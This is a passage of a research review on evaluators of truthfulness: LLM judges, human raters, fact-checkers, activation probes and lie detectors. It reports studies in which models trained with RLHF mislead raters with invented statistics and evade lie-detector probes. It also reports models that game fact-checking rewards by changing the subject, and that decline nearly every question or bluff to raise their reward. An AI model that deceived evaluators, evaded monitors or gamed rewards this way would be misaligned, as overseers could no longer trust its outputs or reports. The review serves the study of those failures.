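In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) found that four of the six model judges in their main test favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a further test did the same. The replies and human votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. The researchers grouped pairs of replies by their difference in perplexity and compared how often the judges and the people chose the first reply.

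All three studies report correlations. None rewrote texts to change only their perplexity, so the judges may have responded to something that goes with predictability, such as a plain style. The judges are also several generations old. The studies show which ordinary texts a judge overrates, but they don't show what a model would learn from that bias because none of them trained a model against its judges.

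### Do judges favour their own answers?

A model usually assigns high likelihood to its own text, so a judge biased towards likely text could favour its own answers. Wataoka and colleagues found that when people preferred GPT-4's reply to another model's, GPT-4's verdict matched theirs 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other reply, it matched only 42.5% of the time. GPT-4 showed the largest bias of the judges they tested, but they could not obtain perplexities from it and so could not test whether likelihood explained its bias.

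Other researchers have suggested that models favour their own writing because they recognise it. Earlier studies counted cases in which a judge voted for its own answer although a rival's was better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that such votes may simply reflect poor judgement, since a model that answers a question badly may also be bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them.

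To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared the judge's votes on its own losing answers with its votes when each was replaced by another model's answer that had also lost to the same rival. On TruthfulQA, for example, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own losing answers an average probability of 37.6% of being the better ones, only 9.1 percentage points more than it gave other models' losing answers.

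Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier studies, using 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. With the control applied, about half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect. The control accounted for 68% on TruthfulQA, compared with 83% on translation and 99% on a set of mathematics problems. The TruthfulQA figure is less certain because three other language models judged which answers were better.

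This weakens the claim that judges favour their own answers because they wrote them, but not the claim that judges overrate predictable text. If a judge overrates both its own answer and another model's because they are predictable, the comparison subtracts that effect. Wataoka and colleagues had also found that most judges preferred low-perplexity replies about equally whether or not they had written them.

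Roytburg and colleagues attribute the 89.6% to the judges' uncertainty, but the control directly shows only that authorship made little difference. To support their explanation, they report a preliminary analysis in which the entropy of a judge's votes on its own losing answers correlated at 0.85 with the entropy of its votes on other models' losing answers.

The distinction matters less for a truth filter, because passing a false text does the same harm whoever wrote it. In the TruthfulQA example, Llama-3.1-8B still gave other models' losing answers a probability of about 28%.

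### What human raters accept

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer. They then use the reward model's scores to train the original model, so any weakness the raters share can end up in the reward. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. Overconfidence matters most here, because a reward model can favor an answer for sounding certain even when it is false.

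*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers more convincing to people. One task used questions from QuALITY about passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other task used programming problems from APPS, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

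Wen and colleagues trained the QuALITY model with two reward models, one that imitated people's ratings of answers and arguments and one that imitated the general preferences of Chatbot Arena users. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed each problem's two simplest tests, which resembled the checks that raters made.

Training raised the raters' approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The table shows the raters' false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs they accepted. To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated it on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

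| Task and reward | Before training | After training | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 | 59% |
| QuALITY, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 | 50% |
| APPS, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 | 62% |

The paper's summary gives the increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points.

The raters' comments help explain the change. Before training, the model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which exposed the error. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and included convincing invented statistics or selective quotations. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the raters wrote.

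Fluent, plausible falsehoods like these should worry users of a truth filter, but later work has cast doubt on how the training produced them. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found from the code that the QuALITY training had cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the trained model could do little better than guess. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so the reward could depend only on how the argument sounded. When they reran the original setup, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

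Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general preferences as the reward. They used a newer model that could read longer texts, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, and they saw no reward hacking. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas in the original setup it had. So the missing text explains why the model failed to learn the task, but may not fully explain the reward hacking.

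Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three training setups, and they did so without human raters. In APPS, the cuts were less severe and affected about a third of the problem descriptions. They think these cuts could still have encouraged the model to write dense, unreadable programs, but they did not retrain that model.

A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate human raters, who don't have time to check a long source.

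The original experiment is still evidence that people accepted more wrong answers from these models. But it is weak evidence of how much ordinary preference training misleads people, because the QuALITY model's training gave it little chance to learn the right answers. It is better evidence of what happens when an evaluator can't check what it rewards. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that systems optimised for user feedback have misled people in practice.

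Invented references are a common example of the same problem. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that someone has to check the references to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, and that preference training skips this laborious step.

### Checking claims against evidence

An evidence-based fact-checker automates that step. Usually, a language model splits an answer into single claims, the checker searches for evidence on each one, and a model classifies each claim as supported or not. FActScore, an early version, was designed for biographies. VeriScore, which most of the results below use, extracts only verifiable claims and searches the web for evidence. The main result is factual precision, the fraction of claims that the evidence supports.

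Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, turned this check into a training reward at Meta. They first had to make it faster, cutting the average time per answer from two minutes to less than five seconds. They also found that models could game factual precision in at least two ways. A model could write a shorter answer, since one fact is easier to get right than fifty, or it could write about something else. When they asked an early model who Leon Wildes was, it wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

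Their reward therefore has three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer over the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The first part rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two parts count, and an answer in the wrong format gets −1.

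Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of this reward and tested it on six sets of prompts. The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which a different judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Parts of the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
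| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper's main result is that training for both precision and relevance raised precision by 23.1 percentage points over the original model, without a loss of helpfulness. Training for precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, so the gain did not come from training for relevance. Adding relevance reduced precision slightly but brought the win rate back above 50%.

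The second and third rows show why precision is not enough. Adding the reward for detail improved both factual measures, precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. A closer look showed that the model was padding its answers with general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

Training for precision alone did not shorten the answers in this comparison, as measured by the number of supported claims. The 1 added to the denominator may have helped prevent shortening. If every claim is true, answers with one claim and fifty claims both score 1 under ordinary precision, but they score 0.50 and 0.98 under this formula.

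Chen and colleagues used different models to check claims in training and in testing, which makes it less likely that the trained model merely learned what one checker accepts. Because of the cost, they did not have people check the results.

### Attempts to reproduce the gains

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this method and four others (FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH). They first followed each method's original setup as closely as they could, but couldn't fully reproduce any of the published results. They then trained the same Llama model with each method and compared the results on a shared set of tests. The relevance filter in the table removes credit for claims that don't address the prompt.

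| Training method | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision after relevance filter | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 40.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 17.0% |

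FAITH has the highest precision because its biographies are about three words long. Its training data consisted of short answers to quiz-style questions, and its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3 before reinforcement learning began. The only other significant improvement was a small one for Chen and colleagues' method, in a score that combines precision with the number of relevant supported claims.

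KnowRL shows how a model can improve its score by refusing to answer. Its reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model has a chance p of being correct, an attempt scores 3p − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two-thirds. In four of the five training runs by Amatya and colleagues, the model eventually declined at least 97% of the time. The fifth, which used the paper's settings and its preliminary training stage, avoided this collapse.

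The released KnowRL model had also learned to decline most questions. On 500 factual questions, the share it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and the number it answered correctly fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because that figure excludes declined questions.

A model could still get a high reward under Chen and colleagues' method by changing the subject. When Amatya and colleagues asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, one of their trained models produced a statement that it had no information about him, followed by a description of what garden designers do and the names of some famous ones. The answer got 0.93 for precision and 0 for relevance, but relevance could add at most 0.1 to the reward. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model wrote about the Shaolin Temple and got 0.84.

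It is less clear that training made true but irrelevant claims more common. Amatya and colleagues found them in 36% of the biographies from this method, at the low end of the range for methods that wrote long answers. On biographies, the relevance filter also reduced the original model's precision more than the trained model's. The reward clearly gives credit for such claims, but their training run may have been too short for the model to exploit this. It lasted 400 steps, about 11% of the published training, and updated only a small set of added parameters. Because the run was so limited, it also doesn't refute the gains Chen and colleagues reported.

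The TruthfulQA column shows a different failure. Two of the methods meant to make the model more factual made it much less accurate on questions about common misconceptions. Reinforcement learning did not cause the drop, since accuracy was already just as low after the preceding supervised stage. Amatya and colleagues link the drop to changes in answer format. Better results on a fact-checker's own test therefore don't guarantee that a model is better at rejecting popular falsehoods.

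### Gaming follows the evaluator's blind spot

These experiments suggest that models exploit whatever their evaluator fails to measure. The QuALITY reward models could not check answers against the passage, and the model learned to argue persuasively for wrong answers. Most of the fact-checking rewards gave little or no weight to relevance or completeness, and the answers that exploited them were mostly irrelevant, brief or missing. In self-scored training, which rewarded only agreement, models learned to give the same answer to every question.

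False text is a poor way to game the fact-checking reward because part of that reward is precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. If an answer makes ten claims and the evidence supports six of them, its precision is 60%.

| Change to the answer | Supported claims | Total claims | F / (T + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 0.55 |
| Remove the four unsupported claims | 6 | 6 | 0.86 |
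| Add ten true but irrelevant claims | 16 | 20 | 0.76 |
| Add ten plausible inventions | 6 | 20 | 0.29 |

If the fact-checker finds no support for the invented claims, the answer's score falls by nearly half. A hurried rater, or a reward model that can't see the source, might score the answer higher because the same claims make it look better supported.

Gaming decreased in two experiments that changed what the evaluator measured. When Chen and colleagues added relevance to precision, the model wrote answers that GPT-4o preferred to the original model's. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether answers were actually correct, instead of on an imitation of human ratings. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues had a similar result, though they changed several things at once.

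The comparison between evaluators is less secure, because no study trained the same model on the same questions with each of them. No study here directly tested what a model learns from a judge's likelihood bias, either. If the same principle holds, the model would learn to write predictable text, whether or not it was true. This could also affect the relevance part of the fact-checking reward, which depends on a model judge.

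Evidence-based checkers can also miss falsehoods. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims without seeing the verdicts of VeriScore, one such checker. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. This suggests that VeriScore rejects many supported claims and accepts few unsupported ones. But the annotators used only the evidence they were given, not their own knowledge or further searches. If the search results repeated a popular myth, both the annotators and VeriScore would have marked it as supported.

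Using more reliable sources might reduce that risk, but it might also lead the checker to reject true claims. When Amatya and colleagues replaced the web search with the Wikipedia article on each person, precision fell by about 20 percentage points for the methods that wrote long biographies. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. Some of the other claims may have been false, but many were probably true and not mentioned in the articles.

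## When does training against a lie detector produce honesty, and when evasion?

People, model judges and fact-checkers evaluate the text a model writes, while a probe reads the model's hidden states (activations). Developers can use a probe's output as a reward, much as they do with a fact-checker's, at a small fraction of the cost. Whether this makes a model honest depends on what is rewarded, how many lies the probe catches and how freely training can search for the ones it misses.

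### Why activations might work better than probabilities

A sentence's probability is a single number that depends on length, wording and popularity as well as truth. A model's activations are thousands of numbers, so a probe may be able to isolate the information about truth. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier on activations. It labelled 71% to 83% of sentences correctly, depending on the model, when half of the sentences were true. They found the classifier more reliable than the sentence's probability.

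In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether truth probes detect truth or merely likely text. They trained some probes on simple factual statements, such as the false claim that Zagreb is in Japan, and others on text that stated no facts and ended in either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. The second group generally did poorly at recognising true statements, especially where truth and likelihood didn't match.

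Negation can make false statements more likely than true ones. "Beijing is not in China" is false but contains words that often occur together, while "Zagreb is not in Japan" is true but strange. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *How well do truth probes generalise*, the correlation between truth and log-probability under LLaMA-2-70B was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated translations. A perplexity filter would tend to rank the false statements above the true ones in both sets, but truth probes often still worked.

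Probes can also learn to detect something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark's probes generalised poorly from statements about cities to their negations unless the training examples included both. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, and that detectors therefore struggle with false answers produced by the same recall process as correct ones. This fits the earlier finding that probes do worse on self-consistent errors than on other errors.

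### Lies and honest errors

A lie detector is meant to flag only some false statements. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement made by a model that believes it to be false. "Believes" here means roughly that the model represents the opposite internally and uses it in other tasks. Suppose a model has learned from its training text that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it names Sydney when asked for the capital, it makes an honest error, and a perfect lie detector should not flag the answer. If the model represents Canberra as the capital but answers "Sydney" anyway, it lies.

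Training against a perfect lie detector would teach a model to report what it represents as true, including any popular falsehoods it has absorbed. The model would therefore not be a good truth filter for imitative falsehoods.

A model's beliefs are hard to verify, so some experiments define deception in a way that anyone can check. In the largest experiment on training with lie detectors, an answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts information in the model's prompt.

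### An experiment that pays for undetected lies

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each contains background information, a question about it, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is no.

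The experiment imitates a developer with two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer the lie because they don't notice it, while expensive ones recognise it. To save money, the developer sends an answer to the expensive labellers only when a detector flags it. Cundy and Gleave simulated both groups as follows:

1. They trained a probe on 5% of the examples, using true labels and the activations of the original model, usually Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.
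2. They ran the probe on the other examples and assigned a reward of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a detected lie.
3. They converted the rewards into simulated preferences. An answer with reward A beats one with reward B with probability eᴬ / (eᴬ + eᴮ), so an undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time. A detected lie beats it 12% of the time by this formula, though the paper says 5%.
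4. They trained the model on these preferences and had GPT-4o count how many of its new answers were deceptive.

The study compared two training methods. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is on-policy, so the model learns from answers it generates during training. A reward model, trained on the simulated preferences, scores several answers to each prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is off-policy, so the model learns only from the fixed pairs of answers.

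If the detector catches a share d of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2(1 − d) − d, or 2 − 3d. This is less than the reward for telling the truth when d is above one-third, provided that the model's lies resemble those in the data. The table gives this average for three of the trained models, along with how often each one lied on 100 test prompts.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Average reward for an ordinary lie | Trained model's answers that were lies |
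|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

With a detection rate of 57%, an ordinary lie earned much less than the truth, but the GRPO model still learned to lie almost every time. It had shifted towards lies that the detector missed, which earned the full 2 points. The average reward for a lie is therefore a poor predictor of what a model will learn if training can select among lies.

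Across the experiments, GRPO models lied in more than 85% of answers once the detection rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%. DPO models lied in less than 25% of answers at realistic detection rates. The original model already lied 22% of the time, often because the background information said someone was forcing it to, so a rate just below 25% means DPO did little harm, not that it made the model more honest.

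### Detection rate, exploration and the KL penalty

Cundy and Gleave identify three factors that decided whether training produced honesty or evasion. The first is the share of lies the detector catches, which affects both the average reward for lying and how much the reward model can learn about the detector's mistakes. If the detector catches 70% of 60,000 lies, the reward model trains on 18,000 undetected lies. At 95%, it trains on only 3,000, which makes them harder to recognise.

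Cundy and Gleave also tried a reward model that learned the detector's verdicts more efficiently. Training with this model needed a higher detection rate to produce honest models, so a detector that is good enough for one training system may be too weak for a better one. They doubt that the reward model's ability to recognise undetected lies explains the whole effect. When the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies it recognised rose from about 35% to 55%, but deception jumped from about 25% to 90%.

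A higher detection rate usually means more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave could raise the detection rate from about 35% to 99.8% by letting the false alarm rate rise from 0 to 25%. Each false alarm leads to an unnecessary review, so developers have an economic incentive to choose the lower detection rates at which GRPO led to evasion.

The second factor is exploration. GRPO generates eight answers to each prompt and compares their scores, which shows it which lies succeed. DPO trains on one truthful and one deceptive answer to each question, which makes it hard to learn what separates detected lies from undetected ones. It mostly seems to learn how often the labellers prefer lies. At a detection rate of 82%, they would prefer the lie in 17% to 23% of pairs, depending on whether a detected lie wins 5% or 12% of the time. The DPO model lied in 15% of its answers.

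The third factor is the KL penalty. The reference model here seldom lied, so moving to constant lying incurred a significant penalty, unlike in the majority-vote example, where the wrong answer was already likely. Suppose undetected lies have a total probability p under the reference model. A policy that writes only these lies incurs a penalty of at least β × log(1/p) and gains 1 point over the truth. If the reward model reproduces the intended rewards, lying scores higher after the penalty when p is above e^(−1/β). This threshold is about 1 in 22,000 with β = 0.1 and about 1 in 28 with β = 0.3.

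The experiments showed an effect in the same direction. With a detection rate of around 70%, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when β, the weight of the KL penalty, was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β rose. With a detection rate of around 90%, the penalty made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave warn that developers of reasoning models use increasingly small KL penalties, so a strong one may not be practical for the largest systems.

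Model size had no clear effect between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The detector's AUROC rose from 0.981 for the smallest model to 0.995 for one with 70 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave tested the detector on that largest model but did not train the model against it. Larger models might learn the detector's mistakes from fewer examples, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

### What follows from paying for lies

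By design, the set-up always rewards undetected lies more than the truth. So if the detector misses any lies the model can find, even a perfectly successful training run should end in lying. The 85% figure shows what can happen under this incentive, but doesn't estimate how often ordinary training makes models evade detectors. Earlier experiments showed that real raters do sometimes reward falsehoods they can't check, but they don't do so on every question.

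The incentive also makes the honest results more impressive, because the models trained with the best detectors were mostly truthful even though they could get the highest reward only by lying.

The experiment has other limits. All truthful answers earned the same reward, so Cundy and Gleave could not measure whether honesty made answers less useful. The lies contradicted the prompt, which made them easy to label and probably easier to detect than false claims about the world. The detector's training examples also came from the same collection as the answers it judged.

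It is also unclear how much labelling the detector saved. With a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the procedure needs about 54,600 expensive labels for 120,000 answers. Checking the same number of answers at random would catch about 45% of lies, and lying would still earn less reward on average than telling the truth. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the detector has a clear advantage only when lies are rarer than in their data.

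*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when the reward can favour either honesty or bluffing. In one task, a model judges whether a computer program is correct. The answer "correct" earns a reward of b and is not checked. The answer "buggy" earns r, but only if the model also gives an input on which the program fails. When the program is buggy, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns b, while an honest attempt succeeds with probability p and so earns p × r on average. If b is 1 and p is 0.77, honesty earns more on average than bluffing only when r is above 1.30.

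Experiments tested this threshold on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics, in seven combinations of model and task. When honest attempts initially earned more reward than bluffing, no run collapsed into bluffing. Slightly below the threshold, some models recovered because training improved their honest attempts until those earned more. Control runs rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five models with real checking remained honest, while all nine with random rewards collapsed.

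Rewarding the honest answer more did not always help. When the reward for honest attempts was initially three times the reward for bluffs, two models learned to call many correct programs buggy. The share of correct programs they identified as correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other. Rewarding one kind of truthful answer can therefore lead models to give that answer when it is false.

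### Features as rewards

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, report the most favourable result for training with probes. In *Features as Rewards*, they trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to notice and repair unsupported claims in its own long answers. These claims are mostly honest errors, so the probes estimate whether a claim is likely to be wrong, not whether the model is hiding something.

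Prasad and colleagues trained two probes on millions of claims labelled by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with access to web search. One probe finds factual claims in an answer, and the other estimates whether each claim is unsupported. When the second probe flags a claim, the policy writes a short passage keeping, withdrawing or correcting it. Two further probes estimate whether the withdrawal or correction resolves the error.

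The policy's reward combined the scores from these last two probes with checks that the passage was readable and specific. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the policy's text. Computing rewards this way for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

The trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original when it ran together with its monitoring probes and chose the best of 32 attempted repairs. For every 100 unsupported claims by the original model, the reduction breaks down as follows:

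| Source of the reduction | Unsupported claims avoided or resolved |
|---|---|
| The trained policy makes fewer such claims in the first place | 10 |
| Repairs placed in the answer make the rest of it more careful | 35 |
| Repairs correct or withdraw the flagged claims | 13 |
| Total | 58 |

Only the first row describes a model that hallucinates less on its own. The rest needs the probes to keep running after training. Much of the benefit doesn't require training, since the original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same probes and repairs in its answers.

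The improvement did not come from shortening answers, a common way to exploit fact-checking rewards. Without repairs, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. Gemini picked the trained model's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons. Most benchmark scores barely changed, though MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

Gemini also measured the final hallucination rates, using the same tools that had produced the probes' training labels. Prasad and colleagues checked many of its verdicts by hand. But as with VeriScore, a popular falsehood supported by web search results could still pass at every stage.

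Cundy and Gleave also ran their detector on the original model's activations, so freezing the model can't explain why their results were so much worse. Freezing prevents training from changing how the probe scores a given text, but the policy can still change the text. The two experiments differ more in their incentives. Prasad and colleagues never intended to reward a false claim, so the policy could gain from one only where the probes made a mistake. Their probes also rewarded short repairs rather than whole answers, and training lasted only 360 steps. They acknowledge that further optimisation might lead the policy to exploit the probes.

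### Do the probes stay accurate?

After training, Prasad and colleagues tested the reward probes on activations from both the trained policy and the original model. In one training run, the repairs that the probes selected succeeded about equally often in both cases. This is encouraging because training had optimised the policy against these same probes.

When the monitoring probe flagged a claim in the trained model's answers, the claim was unsupported 85% of the time, but the probe caught only 56% of unsupported claims. Its AUROC had been 0.94 in an earlier test, which was easier because the probe received correctly marked claims. Its weaker results in use therefore don't show that training damaged it. But a developer who had seen only the AUROC might have expected the probe to miss far fewer unsupported claims.

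*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) reports another favourable case, though it concerns padding rather than truth. Parekh and Goyal trained a probe to detect reasoning that continues after a model could already give the right answer. During reinforcement learning, they gave no reward to solutions with high probe scores, again reading the activations from a frozen copy of the original model. On programming problems, the probe's AUROC was 1.000 before, during and after training. A separate model judge without access to the probe's scores rated 73% of the solutions as free of padding, up from 49% with ordinary training. However, the model solved fewer problems at the end of training, 18.3% compared with 21.4% for ordinary training.

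A probe can keep a high AUROC and still fail as a filter. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe on a model that judged whether conclusions followed from a set of facts and rules. They then trained the model with rewards that favoured bluffing, without using the probe in the reward. In ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, the probe still distinguished valid from invalid conclusions well, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.99. But its scores had shifted, so with its original cut-off it classified 55% to 98% of the invalid conclusions as valid, in agreement with the models' false answers. Choosing a new cut-off would have required new labelled examples.

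Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, found a related problem with lies that models had learned through training. They trained 13 models to hide something and kept training examples whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. One model assumed the user was a woman and chose French word endings accordingly, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers then used balanced accuracy to compare how well such lies and lies requested by a prompt could be detected. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers accepted, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

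| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Probabilities of "yes" and "no" to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The last detector, which uses likelihood scores, did no better than chance on trained lies. The first probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold was nearly useless. A judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

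None of these models had trained against the detectors, so the drop shows only that detectors can fail on unfamiliar kinds of lie. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) did train models against monitors in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They found that simple penalties often failed to stop reward hacking, even when the monitors had been accurate before training, but more careful designs did better.

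The detection rates that developers measure before training may also be too high. Cundy and Gleave recommend training with a detector only if it catches more than 90% of lies on relevant material, and combining it with a strong KL penalty, off-policy training and a separate monitor not used in training. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code for a well-known 2025 probe set its threshold incorrectly. Correcting the error lowered the detection rate from at least 96% to 73.2%, at a false alarm rate of 1%. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, on-policy training began to produce models that lied almost all the time when the detection rate was about that low.

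## Can an evaluator be built that does not reward typical falsehoods?

Most of the false statements in a language model's training text are not labelled as false, so a likelihood score computed from that text provides no direct way to tell which familiar statements to reject. Theoretical work suggests that a detector needs labelled falsehoods more than anything else. Labels are expensive, so researchers have also looked for ways to treat ordinary text as evidence of what people said rather than of what is true.

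### True statements are not enough

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a detector could succeed with perfect data and unlimited computing power. They represent each possible world by the set of statements that are true in it. The detector is given all the possible worlds but not which one is real. It receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model under test ever produces a given statement. After each step it outputs an answer on whether the model produces any falsehoods, and it succeeds if its answers are right from some point on.

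Suppose all the statements have the form "Room n exists" and concern one hotel, which may have any finite number of rooms or infinitely many. The model produces every such statement, so it is free of falsehoods only if the hotel is infinite. An opponent shows the detector "Room 1 exists" again and again. The hotel might have only one room, so a successful detector must eventually report that the model produces falsehoods. The opponent then repeats "Room 2 exists" until the detector reports falsehoods again, does the same with room 3, and so on forever. The resulting list contains every room of an infinite hotel. In that hotel the model is always right, yet the detector keeps reporting falsehoods. Therefore, no detector can succeed for every possible size of hotel.

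Karbasi and colleagues prove more generally that a detector can be built from true statements for a collection of worlds exactly when a learner could work out from the same statements which world is real. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which collections allow that, and few do. A detector would solve the learner's problem as follows. The learner discards every candidate world that lacks a statement it has seen. Any wrong candidate that remains must contain all the true statements and some false ones. The learner can then give each remaining candidate to the detector as if it were a model's output, and the detector will flag those that contain false statements.

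Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a mistaken example. Each world in it consists of the multiples of some whole number, and they say that no detector exists for this collection. But the smallest number seen so far will eventually be that whole number, which identifies the world. The theorem doesn't depend on the example.

Detection becomes possible if the detector receives every statement with a correct label, because it then only has to check whether the model produces anything labelled false. If a hotel has seven rooms and the model produces "Room 8 exists", the label "false" on that statement reveals the error. This works for every countable collection of worlds, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

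This second result is less useful for a practical filter than it seems. The detector looks up known falsehoods and doesn't generalise, so it passes a model until one of that model's own falsehoods appears in the labelled data. It also judges the whole model, while a truth filter has to judge single statements, many of them new. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled falsehoods a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong. A labeller who believes a popular myth would mark it as true, and this detector would then never flag it.

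The impossibility result would also not apply if the data eventually included a true denial of every falsehood, such as "Room 8 does not exist". These denials would serve as labels and make detection possible. Real text contains denials mainly of falsehoods that someone thought worth correcting. Karbasi and colleagues suggest that their results help explain why training on human feedback has been so useful. This explanation holds only to the extent that raters mark false statements as false, which those in the QuALITY experiment often failed to do.

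### Separating claims from facts

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe an evaluator that would learn from much the same text as a chatbot without taking that text at face value. Yoshua Bengio is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that is developing the design under the name Scientist AI. Its core is a predictor, Q, that receives a statement y and a context x and returns a probability that y is true. Training pushes this number towards the Bayesian posterior:

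Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

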